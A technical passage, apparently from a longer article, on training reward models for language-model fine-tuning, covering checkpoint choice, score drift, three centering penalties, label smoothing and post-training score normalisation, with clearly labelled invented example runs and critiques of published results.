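The closest published match to the row where accuracy holds is *StutterStigma-TR* (2026), which trained text classifiers to detect stigmatising language about stuttering in Turkish text. On both of its tasks, the average validation loss was lowest at epoch 4, while the F1 score, a measure of how well the model classifies, peaked at epoch 15 on one task and epoch 11 on the other. The researchers chose their checkpoints by F1. For a reward model, the same rule would suit best-of-N but not reinforcement learning,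 where the size of the margins matters.

Changing the labels can also change the margins. When Lin and colleagues replaced labels of 1 with various softer probabilities, the margins shrank by 10 to 18 per cent, while accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points. After they rescaled each model's margins using separate calibration pairs, the held-out losses ranged only from 0.513 to 0.515, so almost all of the difference was in scale. Before blaming memorisation for a change in spread between two runs, it is worth checking that both used the same version of the labels.

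Choosing a checkpoint by held-out loss doesn't guarantee a good policy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) trained several small reward models for five epochs. The one with the highest validation loss held up well when the researchers optimised responses against it, while some with lower losses did not. The losses differed only slightly, so a large rise in loss could still be a useful warning.

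Practitioners' accounts support the order of the tests more than the individual rows. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) organises a long record of failed training runs by symptom and gives a first check for each. If an evaluation result can't be reproduced, it recommends checking the sample size, the settings for generating responses and the code that extracts the answers. But the book covers reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which needs no trained reward model. No account published in 2025 or 2026 appears to apply the whole sequence of tests to a reward-model run, so the table remains a proposal.

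### Two invented cases

The next table describes two invented runs. Each run has a reference set of 500 prompts with four responses per prompt, and the rescoring tests showed no difference larger than 0.04 in either run. The last three rows compare step 1500 with step 1000.

| | Run A, step 1000 | Run A, step 1500 | Run B, step 1000 | Run B, step 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score level | 1.8 | −4.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
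| Standard deviation between prompts | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Standard deviation within prompts | 1.50 | 1.53 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Share of scores above zero | 76% | 4% | 58% | 58% |
| Held-out accuracy | 74.6% | 74.9% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| Stretch | | 1.02 | | 0.85 |
| Average τ within prompts | | 0.97 | | 0.65 |
| Prompts with a new top response | | 13 | | 150 |

In run A, the order of the responses has barely changed and the stretch is close to 1, even though the score level has fallen by 6.4 points in 500 steps and hardly any response still scores above zero. The top response differs for only 13 of the 500 prompts, and in the invented data the two leading responses to those prompts were already nearly tied. The level fell by 6.2 to 6.7 points in every data source, and the token IDs match those used in training.

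The developer can let run A continue, because best-of-N would pick nearly the same responses at either step and the ideal policy under a KL penalty would hardly differ. A filter that discards responses with negative scores would now remove 96 per cent of them, so it needs a new threshold. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) advises developers to store thresholds and normalisation settings with the version of the reward model they belong to, which would keep the developer from applying the old threshold to the new checkpoint.

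Run B's average τ of 0.65 means that the model reversed its ranking of about one in six pairs of responses to the same prompt between the two checkpoints, even though the run looks stable and its held-out accuracy is unchanged. Splitting the 2,000 held-out pairs by source shows where the problem is.

| Source | Correct at step 1000 | Became right | Became wrong | Correct at step 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
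| Writing, 1,000 pairs | 700 | 130 | 50 | 780 |
| Code, 1,000 pairs | 780 | 45 | 125 | 700 |
| Total | 1,480 | 175 | 175 | 1,480 |

Accuracy on code has fallen by 8 percentage points. The standard error is about 1.3 points if the pairs come from different prompts, so the fall is very unlikely to be due to chance. An equal improvement on writing hides it. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) reports a smaller real example from a language model that was learning to write programs. The model solved 340 tasks on the first attempt and 346 by the end at both checkpoints, but three tasks had gone from unsolved to solved and three others from solved to unsolved.

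Suppose the checkpoints in between show that accuracy on code began to fall at step 1100, when run B's data file switched from code to writing. The developer could keep the step 1000 checkpoint for scoring code, but would need to retrain on shuffled data to get a single reward model for both tasks. If accuracy on code no longer falls, the order of the data was probably the cause. If it still falls, the preferences in the writing data may conflict with those in the code data, and the developer should check the labels before changing the learning rate.

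## What do centering, regularisation and rescaling fix?

In the invented run A, the score level fell by 6.4 points, which made a fixed threshold useless even though the model's rankings had hardly changed. A developer can prevent such a fall by adding a penalty to the pairwise loss during training, or correct it afterwards by subtracting a constant. Several published penalties are called centering, but they act on different quantities. A penalty added to stop drift may also narrow the margins, or may barely constrain the prompt offsets.

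### Three penalties called centering

Eisenstein and colleagues square the sum of a pair's two scores, Hong and colleagues square the average score in a batch, and Fan and colleagues square each score separately.

pair-sum penalty = η · (r_chosen + r_rejected)²

batch-mean penalty = λ · (average of all scores in the batch)²

squared-score penalty = c · (r_chosen² + r_rejected²)

Training averages the pair-sum and squared-score penalties over the pairs in a batch. Eisenstein and colleagues write the pair-sum penalty with a plus sign in an objective that training maximises, which would reward large sums. This is presumably a sign error, because Hugging Face says to minimise the same penalty.

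The table shows how each term pushes the scores in a batch of two pairs, with every coefficient set to 0.01. A positive number means the term pushes the score up under gradient descent. The values omit a common factor of one divided by the number of pairs.

| Response | Score | Pairwise loss | Pair-sum | Batch-mean | Squared-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, chosen | 6 | +0.12 | −0.20 | −0.01 | −0.12 |
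| Prompt 1, rejected | 4 | −0.12 | −0.20 | −0.01 | −0.08 |
| Prompt 2, chosen | −1 | +0.02 | +0.12 | −0.01 | +0.02 |
| Prompt 2, rejected | −5 | −0.02 | +0.12 | −0.01 | +0.10 |

The pair-sum penalty pushes both scores for a prompt by the same amount, so it moves the prompt's offset towards zero without acting on the margin. If the scores could move freely, the pairs would end at 1 and −1 and at 2 and −2, with their margins of 2 and 4 unchanged. The pairwise loss doesn't counteract this shift because it is the same at every offset.

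The batch-mean penalty lowers all four scores because their average is 1, including the second prompt's scores, which are already below zero. Once the average reaches zero, the penalty stops changing the scores, and the two prompts remain as far apart as before.

The squared-score penalty pulls each score towards zero in proportion to its size. It narrows both margins, pulling twice as hard on the margin of 4 as on the margin of 2.

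Training can apply these pushes to the scores only by changing the weights, which the scores share. Lowering both scores of a pair therefore changes the margin a little if one response has a longer gradient than the other. With the invented gradients used earlier (squared lengths of 5 and 3 and an overlap of 3.5), a step that lowers the pair's mean by 1 also narrows the margin by 0.27. Widening a margin moves the mean for the same reason.

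### When pairs come from longer rankings

The pair-sum penalty affects margins unless each prompt has a single pair. Suppose three responses to one prompt score 2, 0 and −2. Their mean is zero, but the pairs sum to 2, 0 and −2, so the squared sums total 8. All three sums are zero only if all three scores are zero.

For K responses to one prompt with scores s_i, adding up the squared sums of all the pairs gives

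(K − 2) Σ s_i² + (Σ s_i)²

The term on the right fixes the prompt's offset, while the term on the left, which is zero only when K is 2, limits the spread. The pair-sum penalty would therefore also narrow the margins in the rankings of four to nine responses that OpenAI collected for InstructGPT. To fix only the offset, a developer can instead penalise the squared sum of all the scores for the prompt.

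The batch-mean penalty also weakly pulls the prompt offsets towards each other. Random batches contain different prompts, so the batch average varies even when the overall score level is zero. The expected squared average is L² + V/n, where L is the score level, V is the variance of the pair means between prompts and n is the number of pairs in a batch. With a standard deviation of 3 between prompts and batches of 128 pairs, V/n is 0.07, the same as the penalty for a level of 0.27. At the same coefficient, the pull on the prompt offsets is 512 times weaker than under the pair-sum penalty.

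### How far the squared-score penalty lets a margin grow

The sum of two squared scores equals twice their squared mean plus half the squared margin. Centering the pair removes the part that depends on the mean and leaves a cost of c · m²/2 on the margin m. If a share p of annotators prefers the first response, the best margin is the one that satisfies

σ(m) = p − c · m

When everyone agrees on a pair, p is 1. The pairwise loss alone would then let the margin grow forever, but with c = 0.01 it stops growing near 3.4.

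| Coefficient c | 75% prefer the first response | 90% prefer it | Everyone prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 2.20 | No limit |
| 0.001 | 1.09 | 2.17 | 5.2 |
| 0.01 | 1.04 | 1.99 | 3.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 1.24 | 1.6 |

With a coefficient of 0.01, the penalty acts mostly as a cap. It stops margins on unanimous pairs from growing without limit and shortens a contested margin by only about 5 per cent. At 0.1 it also distorts contested margins, and the sigmoid of the best margin for a 75 per cent preference drops from 0.75 to 0.68.

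### Coefficients and defaults

In both April 2025 and August 2026, Hugging Face's trainer left the pair-sum penalty off by default, and its documentation recommended a coefficient of 0.01. EasyDeL, a JAX training library, turns centering on by default with a coefficient of 0.1, although the usage example in its documentation sets 0.01. Fan and colleagues also used 0.01, but for the squared-score penalty.

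The same coefficient can have a different strength in each penalty. If every pair has a mean score of μ, the pair-sum penalty is 4ημ², the squared-score penalty is at least 2cμ², and the batch-mean penalty is λμ². A coefficient of 0.01 therefore penalises the level of the scores four times as strongly in Hugging Face's trainer as in the formula of Hong and colleagues.

The tenfold difference between the two libraries' coefficients matters most at the start of training. A random score head can easily give responses an average score of 4, so the scores in a typical pair sum to 8. The pair-sum penalty then pushes each score down with a gradient of 0.16 at a coefficient of 0.01, or 1.6 at 0.1. The pairwise loss's gradient on each score is only 0.5 in magnitude when the margin is zero. With the larger coefficient, the first steps would mainly lower the average score, and gradient clipping could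 shrink the pairwise loss's gradient along with the penalty's.

The penalty can also make the logged loss misleading. At an average score of 4, it adds 0.64 to the loss with the smaller coefficient. With the larger one it adds 6.4, so a model that has learned nothing might start at 7.1 instead of 0.69. The loss then falls steeply as the average score approaches zero, which looks like fast learning. Logging the pairwise loss and the penalty separately avoids this. A developer can also remove most of the starting average before training by setting the score head's bias to minus that average.

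After centering, a positive score does not necessarily mean that a response is good. The pair-sum penalty puts zero midway between the chosen and rejected scores for every prompt, even when both responses are bad, so a filter that keeps positive scores would keep the better of two bad answers. The penalty also acts only on the training pairs. For new prompts, or responses from another policy, the offsets are near zero only to the extent that the centering generalises.

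### A formula and a gradient that disagree

Hong and colleagues define their penalty as the squared average of the batch, in equation 25 of their preprint. Differentiating it gives every response the same gradient with respect to its hidden state:

(λ / n) · (batch average) · w

where n is the number of pairs and w the score head's weight vector. But equation 28, which they present as the gradient of the same penalty (without the coefficient λ), has each response's own score in place of the batch average. That is the gradient of a different penalty, the average of the squared scores. It amounts to the squared-score penalty with c equal to half of λ.

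The difference matters because their explanation depends on equation 28. They argue that the penalty restrains outliers, because it corrects each response in proportion to its score, and that this limits the spread of the hidden states' lengths. The squared batch average can't restrain outliers this way, because scores of 30 and −30 cancel out and a response that scores 30 gets the same push as one that scores 0.1.

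In the conference proceedings abstract, Hong and colleagues say their penalty constrains abnormally large scores by centring the sum of a batch's scores at zero. But a zero sum doesn't limit how large the individual scores are, so the abstract doesn't resolve the conflict.

Running the released code is a better test. For a batch with one response scoring 10 and another scoring −10, a penalty on the squared average (equation 25) is zero, while a penalty on the average square (equation 28) is 100 times the coefficient. The margins during training would also differ. At a coefficient of 0.01, the margin of a unanimous pair should stop growing near 3.9 under equation 28, whereas the penalty in equation 25 does not limit it.

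The paper's charts show that the hidden states' lengths varied less with the penalty, on the training data and on all four test sets. This fits equation 28 better, but it doesn't prove that the code used that version, because correcting the level also changes weights that affect the hidden states. Until someone checks the code, the results below are evidence that the penalty helped, but not that centering the level was the reason.

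### What the penalty did to rankings

Hong and colleagues tested three coefficients on the language model Llama-3.1-8B and measured accuracy on RM-Bench, a test that contains right and wrong answers to each question in several styles. A hard pair has a plain right answer and a more elaborate wrong one, an easy pair has the reverse, and a normal pair has both answers in the same style.

| Coefficient λ | Hard | Normal | Easy | Overall |
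|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

Accuracy on hard pairs rose by 7.9 percentage points between the top and bottom rows, while accuracy on easy pairs fell by 6.5 and accuracy on normal pairs by 1.5. The overall figure is the average of the three, so it hardly moved. The most likely explanation is that the penalised models gave less weight to length and formatting. A preference for elaborate answers helps on easy pairs and hurts on hard ones, so weakening it would account for both changes. The slight fall on normal pairs does not suggest that the penalty improved the model's judgement of content.

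For the row with a coefficient of zero, Hong and colleagues used Skywork's public reward model, which another team had trained on the same preference data, rather than rerunning their own training with the penalty switched off. The other three rows are a cleaner comparison, and they show the same trade-off. The table gives one figure for each setting and doesn't report variation between seeds, but the trend is steady enough that it's unlikely to be due to chance.

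This trade may still be a good one. Hong and colleagues cite a finding from RM-Bench that accuracy on hard pairs correlates most strongly with the performance of the policy trained afterwards, while accuracy on easy pairs barely correlates with it.

They trained a small policy of 1.5 billion parameters against the public reward model and against their own penalised model, this time with a penalty coefficient of 0.001 instead of 0.01. They measured the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 compares responses and a statistical correction removes the advantage of length. The win rate rose from 2.59 per cent before this training to 8.41 per cent with the public model and 9.02 per cent with the penalised one. The 7 per cent increase reported in the abstract is the relative gain from 8.41 to 9.02. The absolute difference is 0.61 percentage points, which could easily be chance, because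 a win rate of about 9 per cent on the test's 805 prompts has a standard error of roughly 1 point.

The change in length is much larger. The average response shrank by 39 per cent, from 2,180 to 1,337, while responses from the policy trained with the public reward model stayed about as long as before training (2,247). Shorter answers would be expected from a reward model that rewards elaborate ones less than it used to.

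In a separate experiment, Hong and colleagues treated the reward model ArmoRM as the true standard. A policy trained for five passes against their plain reward model stopped improving on ArmoRM's scores in the second half of training, while one trained against the penalised model kept improving. The penalised reward models also agreed best with ArmoRM in all four tests on new prompts and responses.

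Better centring can't directly explain the policy results, because the policies were trained with RLOO, which compares each response's score with the average score of the other responses to the same prompt. Any offset shared by all responses to a prompt cancels in that comparison. Scale doesn't seem to explain the ArmoRM experiment either, since the policy's charted scores span about 2 points with the plain reward model (from 1 to 3) and 1.75 with the penalised one (from −0.75 to 1). The penalty must have changed how the reward model ranked or spaced the responses to a prompt.

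### Changing the loss instead of adding a penalty

Hong and colleagues also compared three other losses, whose results are in the earlier discussion of spreading scores. Each loss's formula shows which degrees of freedom it removes.

The hinge loss, max(0, k − margin), stops widening a margin once it reaches k. It depends only on the margin, so it constrains the offsets no more than the pairwise loss does.

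The normalised loss replaces the margin in the pairwise loss with

(r_chosen − r_rejected) / √(r_chosen² + r_rejected²)

Multiplying both scores by ten doesn't change this ratio, so the loss doesn't depend on their scale. It does depend on their level, although it looks like a correction of scale only. Scores of 1.3 and 0.5 give a ratio of 0.57, while 0.4 and −0.4, which have the same margin, give 1.41. This is the maximum, the square root of 2, so the loss never falls below 0.22 and the model can't express a preference probability above 80 per cent. It therefore can't distinguish a pair on which 95 per cent of people agree from one on which 80 per cent agree, which may help to explain why the loss did worse in every comparison.

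The boosted loss, which Hong and colleagues call BT-DR, adds −log σ(r_chosen) and −log σ(−r_rejected) to the pairwise loss. These terms fix the level of the scores. They also raise the margin that minimises the loss, from 1.10 to 1.51 if 75 per cent of annotators prefer one response.

This loss did worse than the plain pairwise loss in tests by Hong and colleagues. Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2024) introduced the extra terms in *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees*, the paper that presented the Eurus models, because they argued that absolute scores matter for reasoning. A wrong proof is wrong whatever it is compared with, so a "rejected" label gives information about the response itself. They used the extra terms only on their reasoning data and kept the plain loss for general conversation.

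Hong and colleagues used general prompts in their experiments, where the rejected response is often acceptable and merely the worse of two. Forcing its score below zero wrongly teaches the model that the response is bad. Their result is good evidence against using the loss on ordinary preference pairs, but it doesn't test the case Yuan and colleagues made. Fan and colleagues' rankings place the Eurus reward model third among models with seven billion parameters on RewardBench 2, with a score of 58.1. This shows that a reward model trained with the loss can be good, though the data and the base model could also account for the result.

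### Centering on noisy web text

Fan and colleagues had more reason than most to limit scores. Their reward models learned to reject wrong continuations of a web page, but these can be sensible, so the team feared that training would produce large, overconfident margins. To test the squared-score penalty, they trained a three-billion-parameter model with and without it on 11 million tokens of mathematical web text. The table gives the gains in percentage points over the same model before training.

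| Measure | Without centering | With centering |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2, mathematics | 16.9 | 16.4 |
| RewardBench 2, safety | 5.9 | 5.7 |
| RewardBench 2, other subjects | 8.6 | 7.4 |
| RewardBench 2, average | 6.4 | 7.7 |
| Best-of-N on school mathematics | 2.8 | 5.4 |

The model without centering has the larger gain in every subject but the smaller gain on average. This can happen because each figure, including the average, is the highest point of its own learning curve. Without centering, the subjects peaked at different times, so no single checkpoint did well in all of them. Using the highest point also inflates the gain more for curves that fluctuate more. The average is more useful because a developer has to choose one checkpoint, but the centered model's 1.3-point advantage comes from a single seed.

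Centring made a more striking difference in the best-of-N test, where a policy with eight billion parameters wrote up to 32 solutions to each school maths problem in the GSM8K dataset and the reward model picked one. The centred model's choices improved as the number of solutions grew, then levelled off. The uncentred model did best with few solutions, got worse as it had more to choose from, and eventually did worse than a random pick. The paper gives the centred model's gain as 5.4 points in its table but 5.2 in its text, which doesn't affect the comparison.

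Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so the uncentred model must have ranked some wrong solutions too high, and a larger batch was more likely to contain one. Shrinking the scores afterwards wouldn't have helped, because their order would have stayed the same. This casts doubt on Fan and colleagues' suggestion that best-of-N is especially sensitive to scores with heavy tails. The penalty may have worked because memorising odd features of the web text takes large scores, which the penalty discourages, although the experiment doesn't test this.

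Their appendix also charts the scores on validation text with and without the penalty, which is the closest thing in the literature to a record of a reward model's score level during training. In both runs, the gap between the scores of true and false continuations grew and then stabilised after about 1.5 to 2 million tokens. The penalty kept the gap much smaller and the total score close to zero. With the penalty, the gap settled at around 4, a little above the 3.4 that the formula gives for a perfectly fitted pair. The difference isn't surprising, because the penalised loss at a gap of 4 is only 0.008 above its minimum.

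Disagreement in a reward model's training data sets the unit of its scores, so the same margin from two models needn't mean equal confidence. This weakens the reassurance that Fan and colleagues took from finding that a strong public reward model also showed a margin of about 4 on a sample of the same text.

### Softer labels and earlier stopping

Label smoothing limits margins without penalising the scores. It replaces the label 1 with a slightly smaller number, 1 − ε, so the loss for a unanimous pair is lowest at a margin of log((1 − ε)/ε).

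Smoothing can produce nearly the same margins as the squared-score penalty. With ε = 0.034, the best margin is 3.4 for a unanimous pair, 1.93 when 90 per cent agree and 1.01 when 75 per cent agree. The penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 gives 3.4, 1.99 and 1.04. Unlike the penalty, smoothing doesn't constrain the level of the scores, because the loss still depends only on the margin. Smoothing is enough if the margins are too wide but the level doesn't matter. If the level matters too, adding the pair-sum penalty can stabilise it.

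Hugging Face's configuration for reward models includes a label smoothing factor that defaults to zero, but the documented loss has no smoothing term. A developer who sets the factor should check that it changes the loss on a fixed batch.

Early stopping keeps the margins from growing further, but it also ends the learning and does not correct drift in the level of the scores. Stable scores are a poor signal to stop. In Fan and colleagues' training curves, the margins settled within the first fifth of the training budget, but accuracy on RewardBench 2 kept improving over the full 11 million tokens. Stopping when the scores looked steady would have lost some of that gain.

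### Corrections after training

A finished reward model can be corrected without retraining, and the corrections take little enough compute to apply to every checkpoint. The table shows four of them applied to an invented example, in which two responses to a casual question score 9 and 7 and two responses to a programming question score 4 and 0.

| Correction | Casual question | Programming question | Margins |
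|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9, 7 | 4, 0 | 2 and 4 |
| Subtract the overall mean, 5 | 4, 2 | −1, −5 | 2 and 4 |
| Standardise: subtract 5, divide by 3.39 | 1.18, 0.59 | −0.29, −1.47 | 0.59 and 1.18 |
| Multiply by a calibration slope of 0.5 | 4.5, 3.5 | 2, 0 | 1 and 2 |
| Subtract each prompt's mean | 1, −1 | 2, −2 | 2 and 4 |

The simplest fix is to subtract the mean score of a reference set. This would have corrected run A, where the mean score fell by almost the same amount in every data source. It doesn't change the gap between prompts, so a filter that keeps positive scores would still keep both casual answers and discard both programming answers.

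Subtracting each prompt's own mean does close the gap, but it requires several responses to the prompt when the scores are used. Best-of-N sampling and algorithms such as GRPO already generate these. A filter that processes one response at a time can't use this correction.

Standardising divides the scores by their standard deviation, here 3.39, so that different models or checkpoints have the same overall spread. But this figure mixes the spread between prompts with the spread within them. In the earlier example with scores of 5, 4, −4 and −5, the standard deviation is 4.53 however the scores are divided between the two prompts. Standardising shrinks a prompt's margin from 1 to 0.22 if its scores are 5 and 4, and from 10 to 2.2 if they are 5 and −5. Two standardised models can therefore change a policy by very different amounts at the same β. Dividing by the standard deviation within prompts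 instead makes the typical margins comparable.

Temperature scaling multiplies the scores by the calibration slope, which sets the size of the margins using labelled pairs rather than the scores alone. It is the right correction when someone reads the sigmoid of a margin as a probability. For policy training it is equivalent to changing β, so a developer who tunes β by trial for each new reward model gains little from it. It also rescales the level of the scores, so any fixed threshold needs the same multiplication.

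Standardising the models in an ensemble gives their scores the same mean and spread over the reference set. However, each model can still have its own offset for each prompt, which distorts the median and minimum of the ensemble's scores. The pair-sum penalty reduces these offsets prompt by prompt.

### How normalisation became standard

Researchers have corrected the level of learned rewards since they first began training agents from human preferences. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and game-playing agents. They normalised the learned rewards to zero mean and constant standard deviation, noting that preferences leave the position of the rewards undetermined. Normalisation mattered more for them than for most later projects because they kept updating the reward model while the agent was learning from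 it, so drift in the level would have changed the agent's reward.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) extended the practice to language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, setting the mean reward to 0 and the variance to 1 over responses from the starting policy. In *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) stopped rescaling and only shifted the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. The InstructGPT paper likewise added a bias to the reward model so that demonstrations written by its labellers averaged 0, and explained that shifting all rewards by the same amount doesn't change the reward model's loss.

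The later projects trained against a frozen reward model with a KL penalty, so shifting the model's scores once before policy training was enough, and the choice of the penalty coefficient β accounted for their scale. Centering during reward-model training became common because people needed to compare several reward models. According to Hugging Face, subtracting the model's average score after training is still a common way to get a mean of zero.

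### Why a changed ranking needs retraining

All four corrections in the table add a constant to the scores for a prompt, multiply them by a positive number, or do both, so they preserve the order of the responses. In the invented run B, no choice of constant or multiplier would recover the accuracy lost on code.

A more elaborate correction could use a curve to map old scores to new ones. This could compress the tails or match the scores to preference rates more closely than a single slope, but it would still preserve the order of the scores as long as the curve always rises. A curve that falls somewhere would reverse some pairs, including pairs that the model had ranked correctly, because it uses only the score, not the text.

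Penalties during training can change the rankings, as the results on RM-Bench and GSM8K show, but they aren't designed to make the rankings correct. They add more to the loss for some ways of fitting the data than for others, and whether the less penalised ways rank responses better depends on the data. On RM-Bench, the penalty of Hong and colleagues improved the ranking of one kind of pair but worsened it for another. In run B, the level and spread of the scores were steady throughout, so a penalty would have had little to correct.
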